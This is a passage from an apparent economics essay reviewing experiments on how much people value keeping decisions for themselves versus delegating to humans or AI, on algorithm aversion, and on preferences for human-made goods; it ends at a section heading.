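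On each trial, participants picked one of two coloured shapes. In half the trials, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other half, the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The results were random, so participants were right half the time whatever they chose. After plenty of practice, they could hand each choice to an advisor whose success rate and fee they could see. In the trials with gains, choosing for themselves was worth £5 on average, while using an advisor who was right 90 percent of the time and charged £1 was worth about £8.

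Participants believed the advisors were people who had taken part earlier. In the first experiment, they still turned down the advisor in 42 percent of the gain trials where delegating would have paid better. They made the opposite mistake in only 3 percent of the trials where choosing for themselves was better. An advisor had to be worth £7.53 before the average participant would delegate half the time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues subtracted what participants thought their own guesses were worth, which left a premium for choosing themselves of £2.54 for gains and £2.86 for losses. In a second experiment, the premiums were £3.22 and £2.67. Neither experiment showed a reliable difference between gains and losses, so the fear of regret didn't make people hand over the unpleasant choices.

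Participants in the second experiment also estimated how well they had delegated, and their estimates were about right on average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this as a sign that people knew they were losing money. That seems plausible for the group, but individual estimates were only moderately related to actual performance.

The published version, *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), reports an experiment in which participants knew the advisors were computer algorithms. The premiums were £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. The paper lists a dislike of unclear odds as one possible cause. Participants knew each advisor's success rate but had to judge their own, so it isn't obvious whether this dislike would make them more or less willing to delegate.

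### What the percentages are percentages of

A premium of £2.54 on a choice worth £5 is about 50 percent, several times the figures from Zurich and from Owens and colleagues' sessions in Delaware. Korting, who was interested in schemes that let a power company control household appliances, found a premium of 9 to 32 percent above the instrumental value of the decision, depending on the stakes and the probability of losing control. These results vary too widely for a single percentage to represent the value of a decision right.

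The London figure also looks less impressive given how little participants stood to lose. The experimenters drew ten of the 120 trials at random and paid the average result, so giving up £2.54 on one trial lowered a participant's expected payment by about two pence. All of a participant's costly refusals in the first experiment lowered it by about 57 pence in total. In the Delaware draft, each bet had one chance in thirty of counting, so the average premium of $0.62 to $1.19 had an expected cost of two to four cents. The Zurich students earned about $80 each, but 16.7 percent of a typical lottery in the first game was worth about $1.45, and only one of the ten games counted.

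People should in principle treat each choice as if it were the one that counts, but they can easily act on a whim when it costs only two pence. In Zurich, the amount people gave up to keep a decision rose in proportion to the stakes. This is some evidence that the preference doesn't disappear when more money is involved, though even the larger prizes there came to about $36 at most.

Participants also had little chance to learn what control was costing them. Those in Zurich didn't learn their results until the end, and those in London saw no results while choosing whether to delegate. The saver, by contrast, would have some evidence of the cost if her neighbour used the adviser and retired five years earlier.

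Choosing between two shapes takes a few seconds and might even be fun, but choosing a pension fund takes a weekend, and plenty of people would pay to avoid it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choice to fall, and perhaps turn negative, when choosing is unpleasant. The participants were mostly students or people who had answered an advertisement on a university website, and they were deciding about their own small winnings. Except in the 2017 experiment, those in Zurich, Cologne, Delaware and London also thought they were keeping the decision from another person. Someone who hates taking orders from a fellow student could object to a program either much less or more.

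## What people pay to keep a decision from a machine

Ferreira and colleagues ran the Zurich delegation game with 274 principals in France and Japan to test whether people are as reluctant to delegate a decision to a program as to a person.

The researchers varied who would receive the decision right if the principal gave it up. One group faced a human agent, as in Zurich. A second faced a bot that acted for no one, and a third faced a bot that acted for a human who had no say but received the agent's earnings. Principals knew that the bot always picked the version of the project that paid its own side more, and that it drew its effort at random from 0 to 100.

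A desire for power, meaning a wish to affect somebody else's earnings or decide for them, can matter only if another person is in the game, and a desire for independence from other people also requires that this person make decisions. A principal who faces only the bot can have neither motive, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute her whole premium to self-reliance, the wish to carry out her own decision. The table shows the average value of the decision right in points, with 100 points worth €2.50 or 300 yen.

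| Who would take over | Motives that could matter | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| Bot acting for a human | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| Bot alone | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Subtracting one row from another isolates each motive. In France, the estimate is 41.3 − 42.4 = −1.1 points for independence and 42.4 − 36.5 = 5.9 points for power. Neither differs reliably from zero. In Japan, both estimates are negative, though the evidence for this is weak. These results leave self-reliance as the remaining possible motive.

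French principals valued keeping a decision about as much when the alternative was a person as when it was a bot, so their premium doesn't seem to be specific to machines. Premiums in the London guessing game were also broadly similar for human and algorithmic advisors. In Japan, however, principals valued the right to decide 21.6 points more when the alternative was a bot. Ferreira and colleagues ran extra sessions in which the bot nearly always chose the same effort, and found no sign that people were avoiding its randomness. They suggest that Japanese participants may have disliked having power over others and being independent of them. A dislike of bots would also fit the Japanese figures, because the subtraction can't separate it from self-reliance.

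The size of the premium is less certain than its cause. On average, principals demanded almost the same effort from the bot as they chose for themselves (64.5 against 64.1 in France, and 60.9 against 62.6 in Japan). As in Zurich, demanding the same effort could create an apparent premium even for a principal who doesn't value control. That premium would average about 37 points for somebody who doesn't mind risk and picks the effort that is best for her. Fairness can hardly explain why principals would follow this rule when the agent is a bot, but some may have used their own effort as a convenient benchmark.

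### A machine or a stranger

A bot that draws its effort at random has little in common with the AI systems people can now use. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants could delegate to agents that outperformed them. In two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human.

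Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew the agents were better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. An experimenter who had offered only the AI would probably have diagnosed algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human even though a machine performs as well or better. These participants did prefer a human, but only in the sense that they preferred to decide for themselves.

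The saver who picks her own investments may therefore be willing to pay to keep the decision herself, but also to pay to have software rather than a broker take over if she gives it up. As both alternatives improve, she may keep choosing her own investments for a while and then switch straight to the software. Her preference for control would then delay automation, but she would never use the broker.

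Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the same preference for delegating to an AI over a person when the decision has no correct answer. Participants chose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The experimenters carried out the choice of one participant in ten. Some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17 percent of those offered the AI used it, while 6.75 percent of those offered a person delegated. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to a person.

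In the student sample, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and fewer than 4 percent said this of a human delegate. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people partly talk themselves into this belief because it excuses them from a hard choice. In the larger samples, participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. The average rating among those who could delegate to an AI was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, compared with 2.47 in both cases among those who could delegate only to a person. The shift is small (a Cohen's d of 0.17), but the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so it probably doesn't come from differences between the people themselves.

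Keeping the decision cost these participants nothing, so the percentages don't measure θ, but they do show that most people keep a moral decision when doing so is free. People who found the choice difficult delegated it more often. In the larger samples, 41 percent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 percent of those who called it very easy.

Some people will spend extra time to avoid making a decision themselves. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35 percent involved ChatGPT, although this took much longer, and they gave the stranger less than the others did. Their θ was presumably negative. A loan officer who dreads turning down a family might likewise welcome software that does it for her, whatever the family would prefer.

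Choices between lotteries provide another counterexample. The Thurgau Institute of Economics' *Trust in interactions with AI systems* reports that most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their average winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to follow their own earlier choices while avoiding obvious mistakes. This seems to count against the view that people mainly want their own preferences to prevail. Perhaps self-reliance requires making the choice in person, so a good imitation is no substitute. Or participants may just have found the first algorithm easier to understand and trust.

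### The price of the final say

People can also let a machine do most of the work and keep the right to reject the result. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) tried to measure how much better the result would have to be before people gave up this right.

In one experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each offered a return of 3 or 21 percent, and each either waited for the investor's approval or invested without it. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Raising the algorithm's return from 3 to 21 percent moved the average rating 2.4 points toward the algorithm, and giving the investor the final say over the algorithm moved it 0.5 points in the same direction. If ratings change in proportion to the return,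 the final say was worth about 4 percentage points of return.

Having the final say mattered much more in a dating scenario, where an expert or an algorithm picked the match. Having it over the algorithm raised the rating by 1.7 points, while improving the accuracy of the algorithm's matches from 75 to 95 percent raised it by 1.3. Participants would apparently have accepted a clearly less accurate matchmaker if they could reject its choice. They also slightly preferred the human expert.

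When Schaap and Bosse gave another 210 people £1 of real money to invest, returns mattered about as much as before and having the final say had no detectable effect. This is evidence against a large premium for control, but the control on offer was very limited. Participants could cancel the investment and keep the pound but could not pick an investment themselves, so the experiment offered little to anyone who wanted self-reliance. The dating choices were all hypothetical, and the preference for control there might also weaken with real matches at stake.

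In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three. Each color was worth a different private amount to each player. Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own moves, and a Delegate made the moves for the player. All three used the same language model, which traded better than people did. Players could also ignore the help and trade on their own.

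Afterwards, 44 percent preferred the Advisor and only 19 percent the Delegate. Yet only access to the Delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. In every version of the game, the AI's proposals created more value than manual ones, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and went back to the kinds of trades people make without help.

An individual player's loss from keeping control is harder to establish, because the estimated gains to those who delegated were only suggestive. Delegates did raise the gains of players who were not using them by 21.6 percent, so a player who insisted on trading by hand may have substantially reduced her partners' gains. D measures only what the person choosing gives up, so a preference for control can persist at a low D even when it is expensive for the group. The participants also played just one game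 with each kind of help, so those who preferred the Advisor may not have realised that it was less profitable.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people gain more experience. Their 300 participants ran firms in two-seller markets where the cheaper seller got all the customers. Two thirds of them could adopt an algorithm that had learned to collude. It charged the monopoly price of 4 as long as its rival did, and dropped to 1 for a round if the rival undercut it. Some participants who adopted it had to let it set every price until that market ended, while others received only recommendations, which they could override each round.

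Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the algorithm across five successive markets and both versions. More adopted it when they could override it, and adoption fell in both versions as participants gained experience.

Overriding the algorithm let a firm undercut its rival, so pride alone doesn't explain it. Against a rival that followed the algorithm, a firm could charge 3 and earn 180 in one round, then 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210. Charging the algorithm's price of 4 would have earned it 240 over the same two rounds. Participants undercut anyway, and by the last market, prices were lower in both versions with the algorithm than in markets where people set every price themselves. Human control reduced the firms' profits, but real customers would have benefited from the lower prices.

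### Control that changes very little

Having control over a decision may not change the outcome, as household electricity contracts show. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting 2019) gives the example of a household that values an hour of air conditioning at $3. Under one contract, the power company switches the air conditioner off when electricity is scarce. Under another, it raises the price of that hour to $3.35, and the household switches the air conditioner off itself. The room gets equally hot either way, but under the second contract the household makes the decision. Participation in 32 programs that let the company switch off the appliance averaged only 9.4 percent.

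Distrust of power companies could explain much of that reluctance, so Korting left them out of the experiment. Students had 30 seconds to solve a word puzzle for money and could sometimes buy another 30. Suppose the extra time is worth $3 to a student. She has an 80 percent chance of being allowed to buy it for $1.25, and otherwise she can't buy it. If she is indifferent to risk and control, a guaranteed price of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 3, or $1.60, is just as good as that gamble. If she would accept a guaranteed price of up to $2, her premium for being sure of the choice is 25 percent.

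About three quarters of the 180 students had a positive premium, after Korting excluded 137 others for reasons such as inattention or inconsistent answers. A random draw took the choice away, so the students could not have been objecting to another person or a machine making it. Their explanations suggested that they overvalued having an option. If people value options more than they benefit from using them, a company may be able to satisfy them with an option that hardly affects what happens.

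Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus. They told participants that the model was wrong by 80 bikes on average. When participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, 51.1 percent chose the model, compared with 73.9 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Nearly half of the people who would otherwise have refused the model therefore accepted it when they could adjust its forecasts. Showing participants how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice.

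The company that sells the saver's software could use the same approach. Her premium is $250 a year, so she turns down software that would earn her an extra $200. The company then lets her veto one trade a month. If the veto satisfies half of her wish for control, an extra $125 is enough for her to hand over all the other trades. She might still say that she manages her own money, and a survey that counted her account as human-controlled would overstate H.

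But the forecasting result doesn't prove that people settle for token control, because average demand was 190 bikes and an adjustment of 50 was a real influence. Adjusting the forecasts could also be useful. 68 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts. People who could change the forecasts freely were wrong by 100 bikes on average, which was worse than the model alone. People who couldn't change them were wrong by 128, and many of them had refused to use the model. The traders and price-setters also overrode the AI often enough to change the results.

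People's influence can also shrink when they write the instructions and leave the machine to act. In the experiments described in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, participants set an agent's rules or goals, chose its training data or wrote its prompt. They kept full authority over the agent, but delegating still seemed to change how they acted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports a larger change. About 95 percent of people were honest when they did a task themselves, but only about 75 percent were when they gave a machine explicit rules for doing it. These people kept the right to decide and could have chosen honest rules, but many made a decision they would probably not have carried out in person.

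## Whether people want a human to decide about them

A loan applicant can't make the decision herself, so if she prefers a loan officer to software, self-reliance isn't the reason. She may value human judgement for its own sake, or she may simply believe that the officer judges better.

Suppose an applicant has heard bad stories about automated lending and thinks the hypothetical bank's system wrongly refuses 15 percent of sound applicants. It really refuses 5 percent, while the officers wrongly refuse 10 percent. She thinks using an officer is worth $100 to her, more than his $40 fee, so she chooses him even if her θ is zero. She actually loses $140, including the fee. The bank could change her mind by showing her its records, but an applicant with a θ of $400 could read the same records and still choose the officer.

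If people prefer human decision-makers because they doubt AI's competence, that preference should fade as AI improves, at least once they notice the improvement. It could persist if it is based on dignity, on having somebody answer for the decision, or on being heard. A survey can't distinguish these two kinds of preference if it measures only whether people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about whether the human or the AI performs better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) calls this abstract preference a "softer" form of aversion.

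### Aversion, appreciation and a preference for humans

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which popularised the idea, participants were especially reluctant to rely on an algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Their doubt was about competence, but they held the algorithm to a stricter standard, so a machine may have to be much better than a person before people consider the two equal.

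In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, reconciles the two findings by arguing that people tend to prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's, but that their preference is less clear when the alternative is another person's judgement. This account fits the delegation experiments in which people would rather hand a decision to an AI than to a stranger. The loan applicant can't decide their own case, so only the comparison with another person applies to them.

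In *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, Morewedge (2022) argues that people judge themselves and other humans too favourably, mainly in areas where a machine threatens their sense of identity, rather than disliking algorithms in general. If so, publishing the officers' error rate may do more to change the applicant's mind than publishing the system's.

### Separating doubt from dislike

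Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts an economic model of gender discrimination to show how an experiment could separate the two motives. A person evaluates a piece of work and knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She has a general belief about how good each of them is, and some evidence about this particular piece. In simplified notation:

aversion = *wb* + *t*

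Here *b* is how much better she believes human work is on average, *t* is her extra dislike of an algorithm's work regardless of its quality, and *w* is the weight she gives to her general belief. If *p* is the precision of that belief (one divided by its variance) and *s* is the precision of the evidence, then *w* = *p*/(*p* + *s*), so she gives her general belief less weight when the evidence is more precise.

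Suppose a patient believes that a doctor's advice is worth $100 more than a machine's, and she would also pay $20 just to avoid the machine. If she can hardly judge the advice, *w* might be 0.8, and her aversion comes to $100. With good evidence of its quality, *w* might fall to 0.1 and her aversion to $30. With perfect evidence, only the $20 remains. So if people know exactly how good both options are and would still pay extra for a human, that extra amount reflects taste. The model also allows *b* to become negative, which happens when the patient believes that machines give better advice, and that belief can outweigh her dislike of them.

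Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the UK, who earned 50 pence each time they correctly judged whether an answer to an economics question was right. The answers were the same for everyone, but some participants thought economists had written them and others thought chatbots had. Doubts about competence should have shown up most on questions without a clear mathematical answer, where participants had less to go on, but Antoniou found no significant difference between answers attributed to humans and to chatbots on either kind of question. Doubt and dislike could have cancelled out if they had opposite effects, though nothing in the data suggests they did. The experiment had fewer than 70 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small bias. Judging economics answers is also very different from waiting to hear whether a judge will send you to jail.

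### When people know the error rates

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey of about 4,000 people by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch that came closer to the applicant's situation. Respondents imagined that a human or an algorithm would decide whether they won a coffee-shop gift card, received a loan, joined a clinical trial or had to pay a traffic fine. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each respondent one kind of decision-maker, described both kinds, and let respondents switch.

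Overall, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm. When the survey gave no information about accuracy, 65 percent chose the human. When it described the two as equally accurate, respondents split about evenly. Most of the lean towards humans therefore seems to have come from doubts about the algorithm's competence, and one line of information removed it. Some respondents may still have strongly wanted a human and others an algorithm, but many seem to have had no strong view. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62 percent kept it, while 42 percent of those who started with a human switched to the algorithm, so about one respondent in five apparently accepted whichever option they started with.

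Price mattered more than accuracy or speed. When the algorithm offered a better deal, 61 percent of people chose it, compared with 43 percent when the deals were equal. Bambauer and Risch also conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise, since 56 percent chose one for the traffic fine but only about 44 percent did for the gift card. The loan doesn't fit this explanation, because 58.4 percent chose the algorithm for it. Perhaps people want a human when someone accuses them of something, however much money is involved.

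*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) measured how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. The researchers showed about 9,000 Americans pairs of hypothetical decision-makers and their error rates. Some respondents chose who should decide which defendants to release before trial, and others chose who should decide on bank loans. About 3,000 of them compared a human with an algorithm, ten times each. Both sets of error rates were drawn from the same ranges, so neither type performed better on average. Respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for pretrial release and 4.3 points more often for loans.

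These preferences are small compared with the effect of performance. An algorithm whose released defendants committed crimes at a rate 8 percentage points lower would have drawn level with an otherwise identical judge. For loans, the estimated effects imply that a default rate about one point lower would have been enough. The hypothetical bank's system wrongly refuses five points fewer applicants than its officers do. A difference that large, for white and minority applicants alike, would shift choices by about 31 points, roughly seven times the preference for a human. (The choices were hypothetical, and respondents were comparing policies rather than awaiting a decision on a loan of their own.)

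The averages also combine people who disagree about whether humans or algorithms perform better. For pretrial release, about 40 percent of respondents believed that humans are both fairer and more effective in the real world, and they chose the human 63 percent of the time. Another 33 percent believed that algorithms are better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. Bansak and Paulson conclude that beliefs about performance mostly drive the preference for humans. The preference also differed by party, with Republicans favouring the human by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

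That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers had told everyone the error rates, so beliefs about the real world shouldn't have mattered much. Respondents may not have trusted the figures, or may have been thinking of qualities the figures didn't cover. Some may have believed good things about humans because they liked them. The researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, so the correlation fits all of these explanations.

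In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. But in the experiment, removing racial disparities from the algorithm's errors would not have been enough to make respondents prefer it to a judge.

### Paying for human advice

If people's preference for humans rests on beliefs about quality, mistaken beliefs can also lead them to prefer the machine. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, showed 311 students in Osaka charts of past stock prices and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. The students could then bid to buy a forecast, by the same method as in the experiment with the spinner. One group was offered an algorithm's forecast, another the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, and a third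 the average forecast of other students.

On average, participants would pay 4.97 points for the algorithm's forecast, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for the students'. A point was worth 6 yen, so they would pay about 4.5 yen less for the analysts' forecast than for the algorithm's, though this difference could be due to chance. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three and weren't worth buying at any price, while the analysts' were worth up to 1.9 points.

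In a second experiment, 201 students saw after every round how accurate the advice had been and whether buying it had paid off. The algorithm no longer had an advantage. Among students who read a detailed description of their source, the average first bid was 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts, though Hanaki and colleagues treat demand for the two as similar. Students who bought advice also followed the analysts more closely, moving their own forecasts 71 to 77 percent of the way towards the analysts' forecast and 59 to 62 percent of the way towards the algorithm's.

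The students kept paying too much for both, especially for the algorithm. They raised their bids when advice had made their forecasts more accurate, with little regard for whether the improvement was worth the price. This is a reason to doubt that people's beliefs about machines will closely track what machines can do. People could keep doubting a machine's competence after its shortcomings are gone, or stop doubting it before then.

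Investors seem not to care much whether their adviser is human. Hanaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people cared about returns and had no strong preference between a fund manager and an algorithm. But a stock forecast is the same for everyone, and people may feel differently about advice meant to suit them personally.

### The wish for personal treatment

Qin, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) that people favour AI only if they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. To test this, they combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, from cancer diagnosis to sales forecasts. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each kind compared with a human, and how much the decision called for personal treatment.

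People preferred AI when both conditions held (Cohen's d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50).

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the unfavourable cases. The table shows the averages after the researchers removed eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
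|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The −0.43 figure matters most for the future, because in that group of decisions people preferred humans even though the coders considered AI more capable. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives skin cancer diagnosis and film recommendations as examples. If greater capability were enough to make people prefer AI, the figure should have been positive. It comes from only 27 results in 14 samples, but it stays clearly negative when the researchers keep the extreme results and divide the decisions at the median ratings instead.

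However, people can want personal treatment because they doubt AI's competence. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people feel AI can't grasp their personal situations. A patient who thinks software will overlook what is unusual about her expects a worse diagnosis, even if she accepts that it does better on the average patient. In Antoniou's terms, her doubt belongs in *b*, and it should shrink if she learns that AI has become better at handling unusual cases. Another patient might want a doctor's attention even if it did nothing for her diagnosis, and that wish belongs in *t*. The coders' ratings can't distinguish these two patients.

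Emotion doesn't seem to explain the result. When Qin and colleagues sorted decisions by how emotional they were instead of how personal, people showed no reliable preference for humans at emotional tasks where AI seemed more capable (d was 0.18, in favour of AI). Results also varied a lot between studies. Even when both conditions for favouring AI held, the 80 percent prediction interval ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could quite easily find people preferring humans.

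Appreciation of AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Lu suggests that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. If he is right, aversion could grow as AI takes over more jobs, however competent it becomes. But countries with low and high unemployment also differ in many other ways.

### Choices with real consequences

Lu mentions job interviews as another case where people want a human to see them as individuals. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at a recruitment firm with 70,000 applicants for actual jobs. Some spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. But 78 percent of those with a choice picked the AI, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

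Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so applicants who chose the AI interviewer weren't choosing to have a machine decide about them. The AI also let them book an interview sooner, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that the researchers considered convenience a possible reason for the choice. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected to come across better with it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later work by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that treats the choice of interviewer as strategic in this way. If applicants pick the interviewer they expect to do better with, their choice doesn't show whether they prefer humans or machines.

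Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let people choose who would decide. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. The experimenters then paired them up, and each participant chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens, which were worth real money. The human was a stranger with nothing to gain, whose only instruction was to be fair. The algorithm imitated 506 people who had taken a survey about fair divisions. For example, if one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, 76 percent of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 percent.

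Participants chose the algorithm about 64 percent of the time, although earlier research had suggested that people especially dislike algorithms making moral decisions. Chugunova and Luhan had thought that fear of human bias might lead people to prefer the algorithm, so in some sessions they let the human decision-maker see which of two paintings each player preferred. He could then favour players who shared his taste. This didn't change participants' choices, even among those he might have favoured.

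People disagree about what a fair division is, so participants couldn't compare the human and the algorithm on accuracy. They could still have expected the algorithm to do better, because it drew on hundreds of opinions while the human had only his own. Those who chose the algorithm may therefore have preferred a crowd to an individual rather than a machine to a person. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between participants' attitudes to risk and their choices, which is some evidence that participants weren't just avoiding one stranger's odd ideas. Choosing the human was also free, so the experiment can't show how many of the 36 percent who chose him would have paid to do so.

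### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

After seeing what happened to their tokens, the same participants were slightly happier with the human's decisions than with the algorithm's. The difference remained when Chugunova and Luhan accounted for how many tokens people had won or lost and whether the decision followed a recognisable fairness principle. So people may get something from a human decision beyond its result, even if they wouldn't choose a human in advance. That benefit can't have come from being heard, because participants never met or spoke to the human.

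In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found neither a general aversion to AI nor a general appreciation of it. Irlenbusch cautions against treating all resistance as irrational, because it can express a principled concern for agency or dignity. None of the experiments above directly tests whether it does. To test this, researchers would have to tell people that the human and the machine are equally accurate, make sure they believe it, and then vary whether the decision-maker listens to them, explains its decision or answers for mistakes. Researchers could measure how much people value each of these by charging for it.

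Concern for dignity can also lead people to prefer an AI. In *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined studies of travellers and found that aversion to AI weakens or even reverses in very embarrassing situations, because the AI doesn't judge them. A loan applicant with gambling debts may likewise prefer to explain them to an AI than to a loan officer.

Even if people want someone to be accountable, a human won't necessarily make the decision. If a bank's applicants mainly want a person to hear their complaints and answer for mistakes, the bank can let software judge every application and employ a few officers to handle appeals.

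## Whether buyers pay more for goods made by people

A shopper may pay extra for a hand-thrown mug even though a factory mug would hold her coffee just as well. Nobody is judging her, so a desire for a hearing or an appeal doesn't explain her preference. If enough people share it, firms have a reason to keep paying people to make things that machines could make more cheaply.

A buyer may prefer a mug made by a person because she admires the work that went into it. A researcher quoted in ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) attributes the appeal of human art to the time, effort and intention behind it. The buyer may also feel closer to the potter. Across six studies, Dillion, Hester and colleagues found in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* (2026) that people saw art as more authentic when it appeared to reveal its maker's experiences, emotions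 and intentions.

Someone buying a handmade mug as a present may want it to convey affection, while someone buying it for herself may want one that nobody else has. Buyers may also want to impress their guests. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* cites the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that people value a handmade silver spoon above an identical-looking machine-made one partly because it displays wealth. Others may want potters to earn a living. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 64 percent of the readers who said they would pay more for a story by a human gave writers' livelihoods as a reason.

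Machines would satisfy some of these customers more easily than others. A machine that made every mug slightly different might satisfy someone who wants a unique one, and a convincing fake would still impress a customer's guests. But no machine can satisfy a customer who wants her money to go to a potter.

### Gifts, tattoos and spectacle frames

In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) ran four studies in which they described products as handmade or machine-made. People found the handmade products more attractive, largely because they seemed to "contain love". This explanation remained after the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. People were more eager to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for loved ones, but not for distant acquaintances. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when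 they wanted the best-performing product.

According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), the effect held even when customers didn't know who the maker was. That is encouraging for human employment, since most makers are anonymous. But in a study described in QUT's *Made with Love*, people imagined buying a mug for a loved one, and calling it handmade raised the price they would pay only if they weren't "doers", people who like to get on with things.

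The effect can even reverse. Song, He and Jiang (2023), in *The negative handmade effect*, found that people who felt they lacked control liked handcrafted products less than regular ones. Their explanation is that a handcrafted object still seems to belong partly to its maker, whereas people who feel powerless want something that is entirely theirs. The aversion weakened when they could customise the product. If automation made people feel less in control of their lives, it could weaken their taste for handmade goods just when potters needed it most. (This is speculative, since the studies weren't about automation.)

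Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, predicted that people would care most about a human maker when a product expresses something about its owner. They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and to rate their preference from 1 (a robot under human supervision) to 6 (a human). The students knew the results would be identical. The average rating was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for having one removed, a Cohen's d of about 0.6.

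Spectacles gave a similar result. For frames, the average was 4.47, a clear preference for human production. For lenses, it was 3.69, close enough to the midpoint of 3.5 to count as indifference. People wanted their frames to be more original than their lenses, which helped explain the difference, while love and quality did not. Granulo and colleagues suggest that people associate robots with identical copies.

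Human involvement can matter even when the person only designs the product. In another experiment, 322 people imagined being doctors who wanted a printed poster of a skull, and compared one designed by a human with one designed by an algorithm. Who designed it changed their answers by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale when the poster was meant to decorate the office, and by about half as much when it was meant for explaining anatomy to patients.

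None of these choices cost the participants anything, so the ratings don't give us θ.

### Knowing who made a picture

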